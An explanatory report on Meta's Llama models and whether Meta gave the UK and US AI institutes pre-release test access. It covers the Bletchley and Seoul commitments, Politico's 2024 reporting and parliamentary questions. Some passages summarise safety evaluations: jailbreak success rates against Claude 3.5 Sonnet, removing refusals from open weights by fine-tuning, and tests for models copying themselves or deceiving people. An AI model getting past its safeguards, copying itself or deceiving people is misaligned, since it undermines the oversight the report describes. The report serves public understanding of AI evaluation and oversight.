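# Meta and government testing of its Llama models before release

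## Llama, the government AI institutes and what a pre-release test involves

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta has published since 2023. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download and run them. From late 2023 the British and American governments set up institutes to examine the most capable AI models, and asked developers to let the institutes test new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Meta had not given the UK institute pre-release access. In August 2024 the US institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

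### Open weights and hosted models

Training a language model produces a file of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. Whoever holds the file can run the model. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the file. Users type into a website or an app, or connect their own software through a programming interface, and the developer's servers send back an answer. The developer can see what people ask, close an account, add a filter or withdraw the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their main models this way.

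A developer that publishes the file gives up most of that control. People can run an open-weight model on their own or rented machines, adapt it by further training (fine-tuning) and pass it on, and nobody can recall the copies. Officials often call such models "open source", which is imprecise for Llama because Meta has not released the training data and the licences forbid some uses.

The choice matters most for safeguards, meaning the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. To get such help from a hosted model, a user has to get past these with a jailbreak, a prompt that draws out an answer the model would normally refuse. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the filters.

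Releasing a model's weights also changes what a developer can do about a fault found late. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker reports that the US institute found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a hosted OpenAI product, in 2025. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Meta could publish a corrected Llama just as fast, but everyone who had downloaded the old version would still have it. Testing can therefore keep a dangerous version of an open-weight model out of circulation only if it happens before release.

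| Model | Release date | Versions, by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13 and 70 billion |
| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8 and 70 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70 and 405 billion |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Scout (109 billion) and Maverick (400 billion) |

In April 2026 Meta started a successor family, Muse, which has both hosted and open-weight versions.

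### The two institutes

Llama 2 came out before either institute existed. Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, turning the earlier Frontier AI Taskforce into a permanent body, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where no outsider could verify the results. It also argued that only a government could test for national security risks, because such tests need very sensitive knowledge.

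The institute's remit included open models such as Llama from the start. The department wrote that the institute would consider open-source systems as well as those behind access controls, and a minister told Parliament in February 2025 that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* linked the new name to the use of AI for weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

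The American counterpart followed President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency of the Department of Commerce, and has had three names:

- It began as the US AI Safety Institute.
- On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
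- By autumn 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a change noted in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

It is also much smaller than its British counterpart. A November 2026 Associated Press report, published in Spanish by AmericaTeVe as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

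Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model under these arrangements. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and that it and companies would share information voluntarily. Testing was still voluntary in October 2025, when a member of parliament asked about making pre-deployment tests mandatory. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Narayan (2025), replied that the institute tested models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30 since its founding.

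In Washington, Lutnick likewise gave his renamed centre the job of making voluntary agreements with developers. An executive order of June 2026 expressly avoided requiring licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. So a developer that declined a request for access broke no law that either institute could enforce. In November 2026, two members of the House introduced a bill that would make reviews compulsory.

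### How a pre-release test runs

At a minimum, the developer gives testers much the same access a customer would have, letting them send prompts and read the answers. The safeguards are still active, so when the model refuses, testers cannot tell whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or the safeguards are blocking the answer. A version with reduced safeguards, often called "helpful-only", removes that doubt. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK institute helpful-only versions while it tested the protections on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, as Whittaker notes, and let it read the step-by-step reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for misuse.

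Testers have the fullest access when they are given the model's weights. They could then run the model on their own secure machines and fine-tune it to see how much harmful capability returns once the refusals are gone. Any user of an open-weight model can do the same from the day of release. An institute with only interface access to a new Llama would therefore be testing a better-defended model than the one the public was about to download.

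Outside testers have had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model, and in some cases no access before release. When time is short, they rely more on question sets they already have, because tasks designed for a particular model take longer to build. They are also likely to underestimate what the model can do, since users will have months to find out how to get the best, or the worst, from it.

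What the testers look for depends on the institute. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) listed four areas:

- misuse, above all help with chemical or biological weapons and with cyber-attacks
- effects on individuals and society
- autonomy, for example whether a system can copy itself online or deceive people
- the strength of safeguards

An institute starts with automated question sets, which take little effort to run but give only a shallow survey of what a model knows. It uses the results to decide where to send its experts, who spend time with the model and try to break its protections. Some studies compare what people can do with the model against what they can do with a web search. Others give the model software tools and a goal, and let it work as an "agent". In an early test of models already in use, the UK AI Safety Institute and the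 company Faculty AI got past safeguards immediately with basic prompting, while more elaborate jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

The institute could not test every model, so it chose models by estimated risk, which it judged roughly by the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be. A large open-weight model looks like a strong candidate for testing on both counts.

The findings then go to the developer, ideally early enough to act on. The UK institute doesn't guarantee that its feedback is accurate, keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game them, and publishes only some results. While working on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its product and retrained its filters in response.

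Submitting a model for testing brings some delay and the risk of an unwelcome finding, but the developer alone still decides whether to release it. The institute's founding paper says that the institute is not responsible for release decisions and does not intend to designate any system "safe". According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of the institute's later account of its first tests, the institute considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to serve as a certificate.

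### A worked example: Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024

The best documented early case is the two institutes' joint test of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hosted model from Anthropic. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November. The case is useful here for its procedure, since later systems have long surpassed the model and its scores are out of date.

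US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access for a limited period before the release. Staff first ran trial versions of their tests on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results for set-up faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected the prompts and tools, ran the full set, reviewed the results and wrote them up. For many of the tasks, the model worked as an agent. It received a description of the task and its tools, proposed a command, received the output from running that command in an isolated virtual computer, and repeated the process until it succeeded or ran out of steps.

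Each institute ran its own tests, across biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. These were the main scores outside biology and safeguards:

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| 29 hacking tasks at "technical non-expert" level | UK | 90% | 82% |
| 14 hacking tasks at "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
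| 9 machine-learning engineering tasks | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

In the hacking tests, a model passed a task if it solved it at least once in ten attempts. In the machine-learning engineering tests, 0% represents the starting solution and 100% the best human solution. The report gives the comparison score for these tests as 48% in its text and 46% in its detailed results. The institutes found that the difference on the 40 public challenges was within measurement error, and they found no statistically significant gain over the older Sonnet in machine-learning engineering.

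UK staff also helped the model by hand to see how much help it needed. In one difficult task with three security holes, it consistently identified two, but even with further hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the task's central cryptographic flaw.

The US institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. The model did much worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and reading figures, and about as well as the experts on reading tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences, using software tools. The UK institute withheld its biology findings.

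The safeguards had the worst results. UK staff tested the new Sonnet with an attack prompt they had tuned against the older one, without changing it. The model complied with 77.8% of a set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 97.8% when testers tried each request five times. US staff ran four attacks, and under each one at least half the answers scored four or five out of five for helpfulness. Without an attack, 98% scored one. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, so the weakness was not unique to Anthropic.

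NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* confirms that Anthropic had the initial findings before it released the model. The decision to release is easier to defend because the model was hosted, so the company could keep watching for misuse and tightening its filters afterwards.

US AISI and UK AISI warned that nobody should read their results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested a pre-release version for a short time in a few domains, and they expected users to find better techniques than theirs. They had also tuned their agents to the two Sonnet models, which could inflate those models' scores relative to competitors'. The biology questions covered practical research skills but not knowledge of biological weapons as such, which is arguably what a government would most want to know about.

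The institutes compared the new Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of them hosted models. They did not include a Llama model in the comparison. The name appears in the report only in "llama-inference", the label of an engineering task in which the agent has to make a program generate text faster. Both institutes worked on Llama 3.1 that autumn, in a pilot exercise with Singapore's institute that NIST dates to October and November 2024. The weights had been public for about three months by then.

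## What Meta promised governments in 2023 and 2024

Between July 2023 and May 2024, Meta took part in three public statements on testing AI models: voluntary commitments to the White House, a statement at the Bletchley Park summit, and further commitments at a summit in Seoul. Neither Meta nor any other company promised in these texts to give the UK institute every new model before release. Critics began to speak of broken commitments after Politico's April 2024 report, basing their case on the Bletchley statement and what Rishi Sunak said it meant.

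| | White House, July 2023 | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's part | One of seven companies making the commitments | One of ten companies listed as participants | One of 16 companies agreeing to the commitments |
| Models covered | Those "more powerful than the current industry frontier" | The "next generation" of models | Those that "match or exceed" the most advanced |
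| Who tests | Company staff and outsiders, including "independent domain experts" | Developers, with governments seeing that outside evaluations happen | Companies, with outside evaluators and "home governments" as examples of other testers |
| When | Before release, according to the introduction | Before and after release | Before release, and "as appropriate" before and during training |
| Force of the words | A voluntary duty ("commit to") | A shared view ("recognised the importance") and a "shared ambition" | A voluntary duty to assess risks ("will"), weaker on outside tests ("should also consider") |
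| Promise of access for the UK institute | None (the institute did not yet exist) | None | None |

### The White House commitments

The Biden administration announced the first set of voluntary commitments on 21 July 2023, three days after Meta released Llama 2. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven companies that made them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

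The first of the eight commitments concerned red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model produce something harmful. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies "commit to internal and external red-teaming" and to using independent experts for every major release within scope. They would closely examine whether a model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to build and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. They would also test whether it could control physical systems or copy itself, and check it for bias and discrimination.

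The testing commitment was voluntary and didn't require a government tester. Each company could choose its own outside testers, and a hired contractor would satisfy the wording as long as independent experts had some part in the work. Only the second commitment involved governments. Under it, the companies agreed to "work toward information sharing" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, but a company could tell a government what its own tests found without letting the government run any. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

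The red-teaming commitment has no deadline of its own, but the introduction describes a duty to make sure products are safe before the public gets them, and lists external testing as part of that duty. The accompanying fact sheet was more explicit about testing before release, according to PYMNTS's *White House*. It seems fair to read the commitment as a promise of pre-release testing by someone outside the company.

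The commitments covered much less than the headlines suggested. Those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than all those then available, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Llama 2 had already been released, so it was not covered. Whether a later Llama was covered depends on whether the "current" frontier meant the best models of July 2023 or moved as rivals improved. If it was fixed, any later Llama that beat the July 2023 version of GPT-4 would be covered. If it moved, Meta could have kept releasing models slightly behind the leaders without those commitments ever applying.

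The White House commitments also did not prevent Meta from publishing weights. The third commitment was to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights from theft and leaks, and it did not restrict a company's decision to release its own. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

### Meta's written response to the UK summit

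Britain had already asked for something more specific, though apparently not from Meta. In the UK government's *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), delivered on 12 June, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models" for research and safety purposes. This is the closest thing to a public promise of access for the British government before the summit, and Sunak did not name Meta. The terms were vague even for the three companies he named. According to an article in the trade publication Tech Monitor, republished by the New Statesman, the publication asked each company how the access would work, and only Anthropic replied, saying that it looked forward to collaborating.

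Meta described its practices in a written response to the summit, which the online policy archive AGORA dates to 20 October 2023 (*2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Meta)*, 2023). Meta said it had signed up to the White House commitments, which it called "an important first step". Its account of testing was mostly about Llama 2.

The red teamers were Meta employees, contract workers and outside vendors. They tested the model on subjects such as criminal planning, human trafficking, controlled substances, health and financial advice, and privacy violations. They used hypothetical questions, misspelt prompts and long conversations to get past its refusals. Meta also tested whether its models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It described the findings as "marginal" and said it had mitigated them. The response includes no scores for these tests, and Meta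 did not say who carried them out.

Meta's main example of external red teaming was an event at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people probed models from several companies in August 2023. Meta called it the largest public red-teaming event for AI up to then. The testing was external, but Llama 2 was already public, so anything the participants found could only improve a later version.

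Meta's section on sharing information with governments and others mostly listed documents it had published: a research paper, a model card describing the system and its limits, a guide for developers and the licence terms. For problems found after release, Meta offered a bug-reporting page, a form for risky outputs and an email address for breaches of the licence. When asked about monitoring for patterns of misuse, it referred readers back to that answer. User reports are a reasonable way to learn about problems with an open-weight model, but they arrive only after those problems have reached users.

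In the response, Meta did not offer to give any government access to an unreleased model. Less than two weeks before the summit, it described outside testing as something done by people it had hired or at events it had chosen to join.

### The Bletchley statement

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", came out of the summit on 2 November. It is the chair's record of a meeting, and it lists ten companies, including Meta, and leaders from ten countries and the European Union.

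In the main sentence, these participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI within their countries" to test the next generation of models together. This is a statement of opinion, and a company can agree with it and still decline a particular request. Near the end, the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to work together to put the outcomes of the session into practice, but they gave no dates, named no models and set out no procedure.

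The firmest language on outside testing concerns governments, which recognised a growing role in making sure that independent parties evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". The tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Developers had a responsibility to design and carry out safety testing and to fix any problems they found.

Because Meta is an American company, the words "within their countries" meant that the US government had the main responsibility for making sure someone tested Llama. Britain would take part by working with other governments, which planned to share results with countries where a model was going to be deployed. The participants added that none of this reduced those countries' responsibility to protect their own citizens. Britain could therefore still ask for its own test, but Meta had no obligation to agree.

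In the UK government's statement, the UK institute's "first milestone" was to have an evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024, so officials almost certainly expected to get the models. But no company committed to supplying one, and the statement never uses the word "access".

### What Sunak said it meant

Sunak's account was considerably stronger than the published statement. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". He also welcomed the companies' agreement "to deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he listed external validation of the companies and monitoring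 of their models during training. The published statement does not provide for monitoring during training.

His remark about access is also hard to apply to Meta. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* reported that the companies deepening access included OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection. The list was not exhaustive, so Meta's absence proves little. But Meta had not been part of the June announcement either, and it isn't clear what access, if any, Britain already had to its unreleased models.

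Civil servants strengthened the wording too. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page introducing the statement, said participants "have agreed to collaborate" on tests, whereas the statement said they recognised the importance of collaborating. The press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, quoted Sunak on a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. It also quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who praised the new institute but did not say they would send it their models. It did not quote anyone from Meta.

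A Guardian story, reposted by RNA News as *Top tech firms to let governments vet AI tools, Sunak says*, opened by reporting that companies including Meta had agreed to let regulators test their latest products before releasing them to the public. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that Meta had signed a non-binding agreement, but that it was unclear which models would be tested, or when. In *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023), UKTN could not establish whether the deal was voluntary or binding.

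Reporters asked Sunak at the closing press conference whether a non-binding agreement was enough. He replied that he had the co-operation he needed so far, and that "binding requirements will likely be necessary" eventually, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, had joined Sunak's discussion with company leaders that day.

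### Whether there was a commitment to break

Many well-informed people believed that the companies had made one. *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, published by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, listed an agreement "for developers to submit their models to testing" among the summit's concrete results. Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee, described the outcome in similar terms in May 2024, in UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Computer Weekly reported that his committee's report treated pre-release testing as something the firms had agreed to voluntarily. *MPs on AI*, Rowe's summary of the same report, said that a developer that refused access would be acting "in contravention of the agreement". A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, judged that the commitments had "fallen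 through".

robertm, a user of the forum LessWrong, took the opposite view in *robertm's shortform* after looking for the agreement. He found the Bletchley text, but saw in it no "affirmative commitments by the named companies" to submit future models to the UK institute. He suggested that Sunak had an incentive to overstate his success, and warned that critics who hold companies to promises they never made weaken the reason to keep real ones. UK AISI's *First AI Safety Summit*, the institute's own short description of the event, supports him. It says leaders and companies agreed on "the importance of testing" and does not mention handing over models.

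Going by what was published, robertm is right. The other reading depends on an unwritten, or at least unpublished, understanding, which is possible because Sunak publicly described an agreement on the day he met the companies. One commenter who replied to robertm recalled hearing from many people in AI policy, including staff at the UK institute, that the companies had made such commitments. The same commenter argued that a company should correct officials if it knows they are relying on a promise it never made, and that it would be unfair to stay silent and later point to the exact wording. Another replied that this is hard to do while the commitments are still being negotiated.

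The repeated accounts of the stronger version are not all independent evidence of what the companies said in the room. The Institute for Government cited Sunak's speech, and the Center for AI Safety also began from his announcement. The secondhand recollection on LessWrong is closer to independent evidence, but it is anonymous and does not single out Meta.

The case that Meta broke a promise is weaker than the case against OpenAI or Anthropic, which Sunak had named in June as promising early access. If the press reports about access are accurate, Meta fell short of what the British government told the public it had secured, but it did not break any written promise that either side has published.

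### The Seoul commitments

The next summit opened on 21 May 2024, about a month after Meta released Llama 3. Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies, including Meta, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding of the three texts in most respects. In AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to follow voluntary commitments and "will" assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it. They would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, and would not release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company had to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, which Meta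 did in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework. The companies also reaffirmed their commitment to internal and external red-teaming, this time for "severe and novel threats".

The definition of a frontier model was wider than the one in the White House commitments because it included models that matched the most advanced ones. A Meta model could therefore be covered without surpassing its rivals' models. Risk assessments also had to consider how well safeguards would work against foreseeable misuse. For an open-weight model, that should include the likelihood that users will remove the safeguards, although the text did not state this. As in the White House commitments, the provisions on securing weights covered only unreleased weights.

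The language on government testing is much softer. Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", with independent evaluators and home governments among the examples. Nothing in the AGORA copy obliges a company to arrange a government test, so there may be no results to consider. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Meta is the United States. The UK institute could qualify as one of the "other bodies" that a company's own government considered appropriate, so its role in testing Llama depended on the US government as well as on Meta.

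Under the seventh paragraph, which has the same qualification, companies should share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". That left so much undecided that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote a paper about it, *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025).

The eighth promise is easier to check. Companies said they would explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that gave no government any access could keep this promise by saying so openly, but if it said nothing, it would find it harder to defend a claim that it had kept the promise.

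In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Clegg pointed to Llama 3 and new safety tools for developers, and said he looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". His statement did not mention government testing. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong Ho, said in the same release that he hoped the companies would build cooperative networks with the AI Safety Institute "in the future".

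## The UK institute and the reports that Meta had not given it access

The claim that Meta kept unreleased models from the UK institute comes mainly from one Politico story, published in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The story relied on four unnamed sources, and ministers have since declined several times to confirm or deny its claims about Meta. The institute and the companies had already disagreed in public about how testing should work before the story appeared.

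### The companies' questions in February 2024

In early February 2024 the Financial Times reported that AI companies wanted the institute to explain its tests and finish them faster. Gale (2024) summarised the story for China Daily in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. According to people familiar with the process, the companies asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. People close to the companies also pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of the results. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* lists Meta among the companies pressing the institute, along with Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

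Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed governments "should test their models before they are released", and that the institute was now putting this into practice. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that testing was already under way and that developers would be expected to act on any risks before launch.

Neither said whose models the institute was testing. The story reports that Meta was arguing about the terms of testing, but a company could ask the same questions during a test or before deciding whether to take part.

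Some of the terms had been in dispute since the previous summer. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed at a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 to give the government pre-release access to their models. The two sides had negotiated the wording of the promise but not the technical details. British officials then asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

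They also worried that company staff might watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. Under the compromise, the companies would not keep logs of the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not type classified information into the models. They would ask about a harmless virus, for example, and infer from the answer how much help the model could give with a dangerous one.

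Meta was not at that meeting, and TIME does not describe similar talks with the company. The argument over weights should have been easier to settle with Meta, since it was going to publish Llama's weights anyway. It could still have worried about a leak before launch, or about officials judging an unfinished version.

### What Politico reported in April

On 17 April 2024, the day before Meta released Llama 3, Greg Clark asked Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, in the House of Commons whether the institute had been given access to the models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made the changes it requested. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024) records Donelan's reply that the institute was testing models before and after deployment. She would not say which ones, because that was "highly commercially sensitive information".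 She did not say whether developers had made the requested changes, only that the government expected them to take "relevant action" where the institute found risks.

That month, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and that neither had given the institute access for pre-release testing, "according to four people close to the matter". Anthropic had released its latest models in March and had not yet let the institute test any model before release. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Politico that the company was working with the institute on how such tests might run, but called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

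Only Google DeepMind had given the institute early access, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter's summary of the story. The newsletter also reports that other people at the companies had raised concerns that testing might expose trade secrets or slow down releases.

Nick Clegg gave Politico Meta's view on the sidelines of an event in London. He objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said that "our principal relationship is with the U.S. AI Safety Institute". According to the Center for AI Safety newsletter, Meta argued that an American company should only have to comply with American regulations. That is a stronger claim than Clegg made in the quoted remarks, where he named the US institute as Meta's main contact but did not say that Meta would refuse a British request.

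Politico's wording leaves some doubt about which Llama model its sources meant. Models due out "imminently" could have included Llama 3, which came out on 18 April, or the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which followed in July. If the sources meant Llama 3, the institute had almost no time left to test it. If they meant the larger model, Meta had about three more months to offer access, and a story published in April can't show whether it did. The institute also had more reason to want access to the larger model, because it used training compute as a rough guide to risk.

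### How strong the evidence is

Four sources is a respectable number. But "close to the matter" could describe staff at the institute, who would know whether Meta had sent them a model, or people at a rival company, who might only have heard that it hadn't. Readers also can't tell whether the four knew this independently or were repeating the same account.

The two executives who spoke on the record make the story more credible. Jack Clark more or less confirmed the part about Anthropic. Clegg's remarks are weaker evidence, because he explained why Meta might give the British institute a low priority without saying what access Meta had given it. Still, if Meta had been sharing models, it could easily have answered the criticism by saying so. Meta might have kept quiet because the arrangement was confidential, but then it is a little odd that Clegg volunteered a reason for not having one.

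TIME reported in January 2025 that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The last two came out after Politico's story, so Google's was the only early test TIME could identify that could have taken place by April 2024, which matches what Politico had reported.

The one claim disputing the story comes from a participant in an online discussion, who wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had said privately that the story was "very wrong". According to this person, Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before deployment, and it was hard to say more because information about unreleased models was secret.

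This is an anonymous summary of private conversations, so it deserves less weight than Politico's own reporting. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether Meta shared its models. "Only Google DeepMind" would be wrong if just one other company had shared its models, most likely whichever of OpenAI or Anthropic the informants worked for. Politico could have been mistaken about that company and still right about Meta.

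Politico was therefore probably right that Meta had not given the institute access as of April 2024. There is much less evidence about Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. TIME named no Meta model, but "at least three" is a minimum, and it did not identify all 16 models the institute had tested. TIME was also the first to report the Gemini Ultra test, which it learned about from three people with knowledge of the matter. Since that test went unreported for so long, a test of a Llama model could have too.

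| Company | Politico's account, April 2024 | Pre-release tests by the UK institute that TIME named in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Had given access | Gemini Ultra |
| OpenAI | No access to its next models | o1 |
| Anthropic | No pre-release testing yet, but talks under way | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Meta | No access to its next models | None named |

### Parliament's attempts to find out

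The Commons science committee, chaired by Greg Clark, took up Politico's report the following month. In its last substantive report before the 2024 general election, it asked the government to list the models that the institute had tested before release and to summarise the findings and any changes that developers had made or refused to make. It also asked which models the institute had been unable to access, and why. It said the government should name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

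Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee as writing "If true" of the claims about access and referring to the "reported agreement" at Bletchley Park. The committee's press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, however, treated the agreement as a fact. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* omits Meta from its list of companies that had promised Britain pre-release access, naming only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

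Computer Weekly asked the technology department whether the institute had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response. The formal reply had to wait for the new Labour government and came on 10 January 2025, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). It did not provide the list. According to Whittaker's summary in *Governance of AI*, the government said that the institute was working with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published.

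Another law firm, Wiggin, noted that, according to the same reply, work was continuing to secure access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after deployment. So more than a year after the Bletchley summit, the government did not yet have all the agreements it wanted. Meta may have been one of the companies it was still negotiating with, but the companies are not named in either firm's summary.

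A year later, a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their most recent frontier models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Narayan answered on 14 January 2026 that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested" or on which models it had access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

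The question was about models that were already public, so commercial secrecy was a weaker reason not to answer than it would be for a model unknown outside the company. Llama 4, Meta's latest Llama at the time, had been available for anyone to download for nine months. A yes or no would have revealed nothing about how the model worked, although it could have embarrassed Meta, whose cooperation the institute still wanted.

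The same minister sounded more forthcoming in May 2026, when, according to Westminster Brief, he told the Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed models. "Engaged" could mean a full test or just a meeting. He named only one company, Anthropic, and did not say whether he counted Meta as a frontier company.

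Outsiders therefore can't check whether Meta has done what the British government said it would do. They would need to know whether the institute asked for a particular Llama model, what kind of access Meta offered and how long before release, and what Meta did about the findings. Meta and the institute have that information, but the arrangement is voluntary, so no regulator can order either of them to publish it. The minister did not say whether Meta had given the institute access to Llama 4, or for how long.

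The institute also has a reason not to name a company that refuses access: it might lose whatever access that company is still willing to give. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that "we want to preserve our relationships with labs", and that this was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system.

At the Seoul summit, Meta and other companies promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models. Companies usually do this in the model card. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that Llama 4's model card was about as short and limited in detail as the first one for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that AI safety researchers had also criticised it.

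### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

According to Politico's 2024 story, Google DeepMind was the only company that had cooperated. Yet in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, a hosted model, to the public as a "preview" without publishing a model card. It published a six-page card three weeks later, and Nolan reports that a longer document did not appear until late June.

In an open letter published on 29 August by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected to the delay, to the lack of detail about outside evaluations and to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK institute had taken part in testing. Google told Fortune that it was keeping its commitments. It said that its models went through rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was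 "no exception".

Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the release on 25 March. The statement to Fortune left out when the testing took place, so both statements can be true, but a reader could easily take the one to Fortune to mean that the institute had tested the model before its release.

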